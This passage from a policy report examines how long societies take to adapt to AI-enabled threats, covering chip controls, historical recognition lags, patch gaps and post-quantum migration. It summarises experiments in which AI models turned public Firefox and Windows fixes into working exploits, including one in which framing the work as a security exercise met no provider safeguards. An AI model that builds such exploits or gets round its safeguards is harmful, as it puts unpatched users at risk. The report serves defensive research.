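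They propose to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences naming each chip's recipient, and inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. Chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down in an unauthorised country, or need regular cryptographic permission to keep running. Companies would protect their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, though the three consider security against a superpower implausible. They also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with expert-level virology skills.

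Their evidence is mainly historical. They say that export controls have helped make catastrophes with such weapons rare, and that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on arms control because it was in each side's interest. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used for a model and its test performance. But that correlation doesn't determine how much computation a given capability will need in two years, and Toner's objection to the uranium comparison applies here.

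The proposal is most persuasive for biology. A few extra months can matter a great deal if the alternative is publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills while the defences are still years away. A ban on publishing weights doesn't require tracking hardware, but every capable developer would have to observe it, including the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see that this is in its own interest. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, also thinks the United States and China could agree on common safety guidelines, so that attackers could not choose whichever country's models had the fewest restrictions.

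### What restriction costs

Vetting keeps out defenders as well as attackers. Saxe objects that security teams could not use Anthropic's strongest model, which runs on servers that staff monitor for misuse, while attackers could run GLM-5.2 unmonitored. Saxe would give the best models to many more defenders and to the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers also got access. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped US frontier models from helping.

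The objection to vetting is strong once a comparable open model exists, because vetting then keeps little from attackers. Before that, opening the closed model to everyone would end the defenders' head start. Approving defenders faster would avoid much of the harm vetting causes, though small organisations and volunteer programmers may never get through the process.

Enforcement also becomes more intrusive, as Toner warned. As hardware needs fall, the proposals of Hendrycks and colleagues would have to cover many more ordinary owners. US controls already reach well beyond the original buyers. The November rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, applies even when a chip is only a small part of a foreign product, and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. So far, controls have widened mainly because of evasion, but cheaper AI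 would widen them too. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, warns that broad restrictions could also hold back legitimate development in poorer countries.

These drawbacks last as long as the restriction does, but the benefit ends once any other developer publishes a comparable model. If Z.AI had never released GLM-5.3's weights, the gain would have lasted only until someone else released a model as capable. By Z.AI's figures, Kimi K3 was well behind GLM-5.3 at building exploits. But GLM-5.2 had scored even lower, and Z.AI went from that model to GLM-5.3 in only about two months.

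## How long does it take to notice a new threat and decide to act?

Restriction can add weeks or months to the adaptation buffer, but governments have sometimes taken years just to decide on a defence. In the four cases below, the time from a clear signal of the threat to a rule or a budget ranged from four months to twenty years.

The recognition lag has four steps. First, someone sees a signal, such as an attack, an experiment or a test result. Second, enough experts accept what the signal means. Third, a government makes a person or agency responsible for responding. Fourth, someone provides funding or issues a rule, and nobody has to build anything until then.

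Economists who study recessions make a similar distinction. The *inside lag* is the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock and decide on a response. The *outside lag* is the time from that decision until it affects the economy. The recognition lag in this report covers the whole inside lag, and build-out time corresponds to the outside lag. Central banks usually have a shorter inside lag than legislatures because their main job is to watch the economy and set interest rates, while a legislature has to fit a tax change in among its other work.

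### Two attacks in 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers got into the cockpits of four American airliners, making it immediately clear that the doors were too weak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which already set the design standards for aircraft, relaxed them within a month so that airlines could fit temporary bars and locks. Congress required stronger doors in a law of 19 November, and the FAA published the detailed standard on 15 January 2002, four months after the attacks. Airlines then had until 9 April 2003 to install the doors, so the outside lag was more than three times as long as the inside lag.

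The decision looks much slower when measured from the point at which somebody could have foreseen the attack. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and the French authorities believed they meant to crash it in Paris. The United States did not require stronger cockpit doors until almost seven years later. The new doors also created a danger. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

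In the weeks after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October. President Bush proposed Project BioShield, a fund to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons, on 28 January 2003. Congress provided $5.6 billion for it over ten years that autumn, and Bush signed the law establishing the programme on 21 July 2004, more than 33 months after the first diagnosis.

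The FAA could move quickly by changing its own rules for an industry it already regulated. Most biodefence medicines had no ordinary market, so Congress had to create a programme, BioShield, that would promise companies a buyer. Disagreement about the threat cannot explain the difference in speed, since the Senate passed BioShield by 99 votes to none. The government also moved quickly on biodefence when the product and the buyer already existed, ordering 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine in November 2001, less than two months after the first anthrax case.

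### Accepting that COVID-19 is airborne

With COVID-19, the second step alone, deciding to act, took the World Health Organization (WHO) almost two years. At a press conference on 11 February 2020, its Director-General called the new virus airborne, then withdrew what he called "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* explains the remark. WHO also advises on biological weapons, where specialists treat an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise. In its advice on COVID-19, WHO instead required proof that the virus was airborne before treating it as such.

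Signs of airborne spread soon appeared. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March 2020, one singer probably infected 52 of the 60 others. But on 28 March, WHO tweeted that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. WHO began to discuss ventilation by early 2021, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*. It did not change its main web page on transmission until 23 December 2021, when it added that people could catch the virus from infectious particles in the air, according to Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022), which draws on reporting in *Nature*.

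*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the resistance to the early twentieth century, when public health officials were fighting the old belief that bad air caused disease and came to treat airborne infection as very unlikely. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* puts more weight on officials' preference for randomised trials over evidence about mechanisms, such as how small particles behave in a room. Trials take longer to produce results. Protective equipment was also scarce worldwide, so advice that implied better masks for every health worker would have been hard to follow.

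The shortage was a reason to be careful about masks, but not to neglect ventilation. Japan's expert panel warned people on 9 March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, well before scientists settled how the virus spread. In Britain, the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in March 2026 that the first infection-control guidance "was flawed" because it did not properly consider airborne spread, according to Long Covid Advocacy's *COVID-19 Inquiry confirms airborne transmission and recognises Long Covid* (2026). Acceptance of airborne spread did not lead directly to binding rules. American ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in mid-2023, but it is voluntary.

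### Twenty years of DNA screening

Biologists order custom-made DNA from companies by sending them a sequence. In 2002, scientists in New York State built infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, and one of them said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. The defence is to check each order against the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the slow progress of this idea.

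In May 2006, James Randerson, a science journalist at *The Guardian*, emailed the bioengineer Drew Endy to ask how easily somebody could order a pathogen's DNA by post, and they later published the exchange. On 14 June, the newspaper reported that a British company had delivered a piece of the smallpox genome to Randerson's home. BioEd Online's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* notes that the piece was harmless and contained 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 base pairs, but that the company had not screened it.

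Expert advice came quickly. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and said that federally funded researchers should have to buy from suppliers that met them. A government working group, formed in June 2007, chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could update it easily and would not need to set up a regulator. The guidance, published in October 2010, covered only double-stranded DNA and applied only to dangerous stretches of at least 200 base pairs, so a supplier could have followed it exactly and still posted Randerson's fragment. Officials chose this threshold because making a virus from shorter pieces is harder and screening them costs more. They did not lower it to 50 until October 2023.

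That revision had taken five years. The White House started a review in 2018, the year Canadian virologists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review lapsed, restarted in August 2020 and produced a draft in April 2022.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the voluntary guidance a condition of research funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out the details in April 2024, and the buying requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the requirement's start date, he told agencies to revise or replace the framework by August. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who no longer knew which rules applied.

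The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

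Endy, whom Randerson had consulted twenty years earlier, called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker could split an order into many short pieces from different suppliers. The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress would cover them.

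Voluntary screening gave some protection in the meantime. A 2015 review found that most companies followed the guidance. In a test published in 2024, however, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised fragments from which a skilled person could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium replied that the companies knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories and had reason to trust them.

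| Case | Signal | Experts accept it | Someone is responsible | Money or rule | Signal to money or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit doors | September 2001 | Within days | FAA, already in charge | January 2002 | 4 months |
| Anthrax letters | October 2001 | Within weeks | President proposes programme, January 2003 | Money in autumn 2003, law in July 2004 | 2 years to money, nearly 3 to law |
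| Airborne COVID-19 | March 2020 | WHO, December 2021 | No single body | Voluntary US standard, mid-2023 | Over 3 years |
| Synthetic DNA | June 2006 | Advisory board, December 2006 | Working group, June 2007 | Voluntary guidance in 2010, funding rule in 2026 | 4 years to guidance, 20 to the rule |

Four cases are too few to establish a typical lag, and people remember these because they were dramatic or went badly. The cases do suggest that a death toll speeds up acceptance of a threat more than it speeds up the later steps. An agency that already has the power and money to act can skip most of the wait.

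### Do tests of AI models give earlier warning?

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, so in principle defenders can learn of a threat before any attack. In 2025, such tests did lead to quick decisions, at least inside the companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, including filters against help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. In a small trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a bioweapon had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent on 17 July, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

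Both companies could act fast because they had written down beforehand which abilities would call for which safeguards, and because the people who saw the test results could also order the safeguards. But those safeguards restrict only the companies' own models and don't help a hospital or a DNA supplier defend itself. The November 2026 screening policy came more than 17 months after the release of Claude Opus 4, and the tests had less influence on it than this sequence suggests, because Trump had ordered the policy two weeks before the release. A separate White House policy on high-risk biology calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Such monitoring may reveal the next threat sooner, but defences against it would still have to be built.

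Hacking followed a similar course in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and on 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) acknowledges that "these actions are not new" in urging organisations to take unnecessary systems offline, install fixes faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, control who can log in, and rehearse for break-ins.

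Governments accepted this signal in under three months, which was very fast compared with the airborne-virus dispute. They also got the timing right, since GLM-5.3 became downloadable about two months later. But the statement contains no order, budget or deadline, and it leaves the work to company boards. The day after the warning, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations and that the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some experts also questioned how new the danger was, since researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. By June, the first two steps were mostly complete, but the last two had hardly begun.

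Tests also give limited early warning because they detect an ability only once a model has it. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave little hint of the jump to Mythos Preview. Testing before release adds only the weeks of warning between the first result and the launch. Earlier warning requires a forecast, which is easier to dispute than a test result.

### False alarms and the price of proof

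OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2 is the best-known AI warning that people judged premature. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers called this hype. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy in August.

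The false alarm did little harm. Other researchers waited nine months for access to one model, and OpenAI lost some credibility. Machine-written spam did become common later, with better models, so OpenAI was wrong mainly about the timing. The lost credibility may still matter, because people who have heard one premature warning are slower to believe the next.

A false alarm about disease did far more harm. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza that resembled the 1918 strain. On 24 March, only seven weeks later, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder that can paralyse) in about one in 100,000 of them, and the government stopped the programme that December. Neustadt and Fineberg, who reviewed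 the affair for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine in the summer and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *C* the cost of the defence, and *H* the extra harm if the defence arrives late because the government waited for proof. If the government acts at once and the alarm is false, it wastes *C*, so the expected waste is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits, the expected loss is *pH*. It should act at once when

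*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If a threat has a 50% chance of being real, the government should act if delay would do more harm than the defence costs. At a 10% chance, the harm has to be over nine times the cost, and at 1% it has to be over 99 times. Pandemics can meet even the 1% threshold. If waiting would add $1 trillion of harm and the defence costs $10 billion, a 1% chance is enough to justify acting.

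Both sides can dispute the inputs. The calculation assumes that waiting will settle the question and that the government will then act, and the history of DNA screening is a reason to doubt both. Epstein and colleagues still find that some experts consider screening requirements largely for show, while others think a catastrophe is possible without them. On the other side, *C* should include the harm the defence itself can do, as in 1976, and the loss of trust after a false alarm. But everyday benefits reduce *C*. Cleaner indoor air, for example, prevents ordinary colds and flu, so part of the money is well spent even if no engineered virus ever appears.

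A government can also usually act in stages, requiring stronger evidence for stages that cost more or are harder to undo.

| Commitment | Evidence that would justify it | Example of such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named official, a plan, a rehearsal | A plausible argument that the attack is possible | Proposals in 2004 to screen all DNA orders |
| Technical standards, prototypes, standby contracts | A laboratory demonstration or a steady trend in test results | The synthetic poliovirus of 2002 |
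| Safeguards that can be lifted later | A test that can no longer rule out serious harm | The trial of Claude Opus 4 |
| Stockpiles, factories, refitted buildings | Agreement among independent testers, a first attack, or large everyday benefits | The anthrax letters |
| Measures that put people at risk, such as mass vaccination | Signs that the threat is spreading | Missing in 1976 |

By this standard, the response to Mythos Preview was too weak. By the summer of 2026, several independent testers had measured large advances in AI hacking, and faster patching helps against any attacker, so the evidence justified deadlines and funding as well as advice. The evidence on biology is weaker. It justifies standby contracts and screening rules now, but the case for refitting many buildings depends more on the everyday benefits of clean air and the risk of natural pandemics.

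### Deciding before the threat arrives

If the recognition lag is measured from when a frontier model first shows a capability, it can be negative, because defenders can decide to act on a forecast. NIST began choosing encryption to resist quantum computers in 2016, when nobody had a quantum computer that could break the encryption then in use. Similarly, WHO recommends influenza vaccine strains each February for the following northern winter, and manufacturers start work before knowing which strains will arrive. Influenza is already accepted as a threat, and the vaccines already have buyers.

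The exposure formula counts the recognition lag from the warning, so if a government decides before the capability appears, the lag is shorter than the advance warning. In the earlier example of refitting buildings, exposure lasted 47 months. If forecasters instead give 24 months of warning rather than one, and the government decides after six months rather than 18, the decision comes 18 months before the capability appears. With the same 36 months of building work and six-month diffusion lag, exposure falls to 12 months.

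Forecasts can also lead to poorly targeted decisions. In December 2004, the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, more than 13 years before the horsepox paper showed a method that would probably work. But the law covered any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. Two years later, the government's advisory board recommended repealing the law.

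Governments could avoid some of this delay by following Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 example and agreeing in advance which test results would release funding or bring rules into force. Officials would then debate the threshold while there was still time, and a result that crossed it would trigger the agreed response. This works only if the agreement is still in place when it is needed. A new administration cancelled the 2024 screening framework within days of its start date, and preparedness funding tends to shrink after a crisis.

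## How quickly can software and infrastructure be fixed?

Once somebody decides to act, software is usually the quickest defence to build, because a developer can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines. But many organisations take more than a month to install an important fix everywhere, and replacing the encryption that protects the internet takes well over a decade.

### From discovery to installation

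A flaw goes through five stages before users are safe from it: somebody discovers it, the developers confirm it, they write a fix, they release the fix, and users install it.

Finding a flaw is the least predictable stage. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read a server's memory, went unnoticed for two years until researchers found it in 2014. AI has made deliberate searches much faster. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks.

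Developers confirm a flaw by reproducing it and judging how serious it is. This can take minutes if the report includes a working demonstration, but AI has increased the number of reports, and many projects have only a few volunteers to read them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, some programmes that paid for reports have closed because of the backlog, including the one run by cURL, a data-transfer tool built into many devices. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, also uncovered flaws faster than developers could fix them.

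Developers can write a fix quickly when the matter is urgent. In March 2024, Mozilla fixed two Firefox flaws one day after a researcher demonstrated them at a hacking contest. Fixes usually take longer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, found that in 2021 developers took an average of 52 days to release a fix after receiving its report. Project Zero normally publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists.

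A finished fix then waits for the next release. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, though it releases the most critical ones sooner. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait is about half the interval between releases, or three to four days on a weekly schedule and about 15 days on a monthly one.

Installation is often the longest stage. Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates across an organisation, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled computers and forces a restart on day 11.

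| Stage | Fast end | Slow end |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Days or weeks of searching with AI | Years unnoticed |
| Confirmation | Minutes, with a working demonstration | No limit, where reports pile up |
| Writing the fix | About a day | Around 90 days |
| Release | Up to a week (Firefox, Chrome) | Up to a month (Windows) |
| Installation | 7 to 11 days (Windows Autopatch) | 43 days for a typical organisation, and often never |

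Verizon's annual report on data breaches is the best regular evidence on how organisations patch. For the 2026 edition, the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records of flaws and their repair (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The records cover flaws on a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which includes only flaws that attackers have already used, so organisations had every reason to fix them first. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median presumably excludes flaws that organisations had not finished fixing, so the true delay is longer.

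Part of the reason is that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed began with an exploited flaw, compared with 13% that began with a stolen password. In the previous year's report, passwords were slightly more common, at 22% to 20%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the change. That is plausible, because the data end before Mythos Preview or any comparable open model existed.

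The US government has responded with much shorter deadlines for its own agencies. A directive CISA (2026) issued on 10 June ranks each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, whether a successful attacker gains control of the system, and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines.

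CISA expects agencies to find the time by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline and expects such deadlines to come up often. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the limit extremely aggressive and points out that it assumes a fix already exists. Private companies don't have to follow the directive.

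### Why a published fix helps attackers

A fix changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone can locate the fault by comparing the old and new versions. Developers of open-source software such as Firefox often publish the changed code before they ship it to users, in which case the patch gap includes both the wait for the release and the wait for installation. With closed software such as Windows, outsiders normally first see the change when Microsoft ships it, so the gap is only the wait for installation.

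Until recently, working backwards from a fix to an attack took scarce expertise and a lot of time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital and health trusts in England's National Health Service, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

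The time an attacker has to exploit a flaw is the patch gap minus the time it takes to build the attack. An organisation that installs a fix in 43 days is vulnerable for 13 days if the attack takes 30 days to build, and for 41 days if it takes two. Two experiments in 2026 measured how much AI has shortened the time needed to build an attack.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested six of the company's models on flaws whose fixes were already public. They chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages. Each model received the code change and copies of the engine from before and after it, but had no internet access and none of Mozilla's private notes. It first had to crash the old version but not the new one, which proved it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into a working exploit.

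Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for 8. Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits with its safeguards turned off. Claude Opus 4.5 produced two crashes and no exploits, so most of this ability appeared within a few model generations. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. These times use the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts at once to match them.

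The median time from a public fix to the Firefox release containing it was 19 days. In one case, Mythos Preview produced an exploit in less than an hour, while users would have had to wait another 18 days for the fix. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because its defences are close to the best case, and most other software takes longer to update.

For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used 21 fixes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each fixed a flaw that would let an attacker with limited access to a computer take full control. The models had to work from the compiled programs that Microsoft ships, without the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws and gained full control using 8. No other model gained full control. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have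 finished all eight before any computer on the Autopatch schedule had received the update.

The results also cast doubt on the ratings that organisations use to decide what to fix first. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14. But it took full control with only one of the flaws rated "unlikely", so the ratings may still partly reflect how hard a complete attack is.

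Neither test was a full attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, and the Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the computer. In June, Mythos Preview was still restricted to approved organisations.

### Epoch AI's test with an open model

Four months later, anyone could download a model able to do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The model attacked the complete browser, in every version that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that had not yet shipped, and had 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from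 a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's fastest success took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 in all, much of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the target. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay some of those costs, but only once. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

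GLM-5.3's six successes out of six do not show that it is better than Mythos Preview, which succeeded with 8 fixes out of 18, because Anthropic counted each fix separately, while Epoch AI's attacker needed only one useful fix per release. At a success rate of 8 in 18, five independent fixes would give a 95% chance of at least one exploit. Firefox's other protections stopped GLM-5.3 at first. To get past them on the most recent versions, it combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. This should make the next attack harder.

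The same approach failed against Chrome after about another $100,000 of computation, so two browsers with similar release schedules can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

### Shortening the patch gap

Mozilla has already cut the interval between its small updates from about a month to about a week. But Firefox was on roughly that schedule during Epoch AI's experiment, and GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Some fixes can also take longer than a week to ship because they first go through a test version of the browser. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes out of testing faster and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them.

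Installing updates faster leaves less time for the testing and gradual rollouts that catch faulty ones. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries. A hospital that installs every fix on the first day lowers its risk of attack but raises its risk of this kind of failure. CISA's ranking is a sensible compromise because it limits urgent patching to cases where an attack is most likely or would do the most damage, but it depends on ratings that AI may be making less reliable.

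Developers can also keep a fix private until they ship it. This removes the first part of the patch gap, and in Firefox's case GLM-5.3 would not have had the published fixes it started from. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, where volunteers check one another's work in public and many other products copy the code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now work out a flaw from small public clues, so a formal agreement to keep the details secret protects less than it used to. The Windows test also shows that a model can recover the flaw from the compiled program once the fix is released, so secrecy does not protect users who install it late.

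If both measures worked perfectly, the gap would shrink to the time users take to install an update. That could be a day or two for browsers, but it would still be 43 days for the typical organisation in Verizon's data, so installation is the stage with the most room for improvement.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

A more lasting remedy is to write software with fewer flaws. Much of the world's essential software is written in C or C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Google and Microsoft have each found that such mistakes cause about 70% of the serious security flaws in some of their main products. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes because the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might contain them.

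Google's Android operating system is the best evidence that adopting memory-safe languages works. Memory mistakes accounted for 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The share fell mainly because Google wrote new code in these languages. It left most of the old code alone, because recently written code contains most of the flaws.

That is a large improvement, but it took five years at a company with thousands of engineers. Mozilla has included Rust in Firefox since 2016, and the browser's JavaScript engine still had memory flaws that Anthropic's models exploited in 2026. A memory-safe program can have other faults, such as a missing password check. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting the most critical components first and, where rewriting is too slow, adding protections in the processor or operating system that block a whole type of attack. AI may speed up rewriting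 and ordinary fixes, but developers still have to check and ship the result.

Some equipment will get neither a quick fix nor a rewrite. Factory controllers, medical scanners and cheap internet-connected devices may run for many years on software that only the manufacturer can change, and their owners may be able to switch them off only during a planned shutdown. Devices that do get updates can also stay vulnerable for a long time. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2025 report, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in their firewalls, routers and other network-edge equipment during the year. These devices are attractive targets because they face the internet directly. Where no fix is coming, the owner can disconnect the device, put a better-protected system in front of it, or replace it when the equipment budget allows.

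### Cryptography takes decades to replace

Cryptography is the clearest example of software that behaves like infrastructure. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and lets a computer check that a message or update came from its supposed sender. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. *Post-quantum* cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that experts believe even a quantum computer could not solve.

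NIST published its three main post-quantum cryptography standards on 13 August 2024, eight years after its search began. ML-KEM is for agreeing keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. A 2022 presidential memorandum had set a target of 2035, 19 years after the search began, for moving the US government off methods vulnerable to quantum computers.

An executive order of 22 June 2026 brought forward part of the migration to post-quantum cryptography. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) sets out the phases for civilian agencies. They are to list their cryptography and plan the migration in 2026 and 2027, run pilots until 2028, and move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030. Digital signatures on those systems are to follow in 2031, and everything else by 2035.

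Keys come first because an enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when the means exist, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already preparing to do. Forging a signature, by contrast, works only while somebody still trusts the old method. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem with recorded messages as an inequality. If information must stay secret for *x* years, migration takes *y* years, and an attacker will be able to break the old method in *z* years, some secrets will leak when

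*x* + *y* > *z*

No later fix can protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded. If an agency sends information that must stay secret for ten years and switches to a new encryption method at the end of 2030, that information is safe only if nobody can break the old method before the end of 2040.

The first obstacle is that organisations don't know everywhere they use cryptography. It is built into websites, door passes, payment terminals, cars and purchased software. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes experts who say many agencies cannot confidently identify what protects their systems. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new method before either can rely on it, and some hardware cannot run it. Geller's *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (2026) reports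 that US government auditors found in October 2026 that agencies were failing to prepare.

The change can be much faster where a few companies control both ends of the connection. By October 2025, more than half of the web traffic that people sent through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web, used post-quantum key agreement. Browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on through ordinary updates, and most users never noticed.

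### The acceleration of December 2026

The deadlines were set with the danger from quantum computers in mind, but AI now poses a second one. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither result affected systems in use.

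On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. For systems that cannot yet change, the NSA suggested larger versions of existing methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

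Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how they found the weaknesses. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier.

| Deadline | What has to change |
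|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems |
| 2029 | Google's own systems |
| End of 2030 | Key agreement in the most important systems of US civilian agencies |
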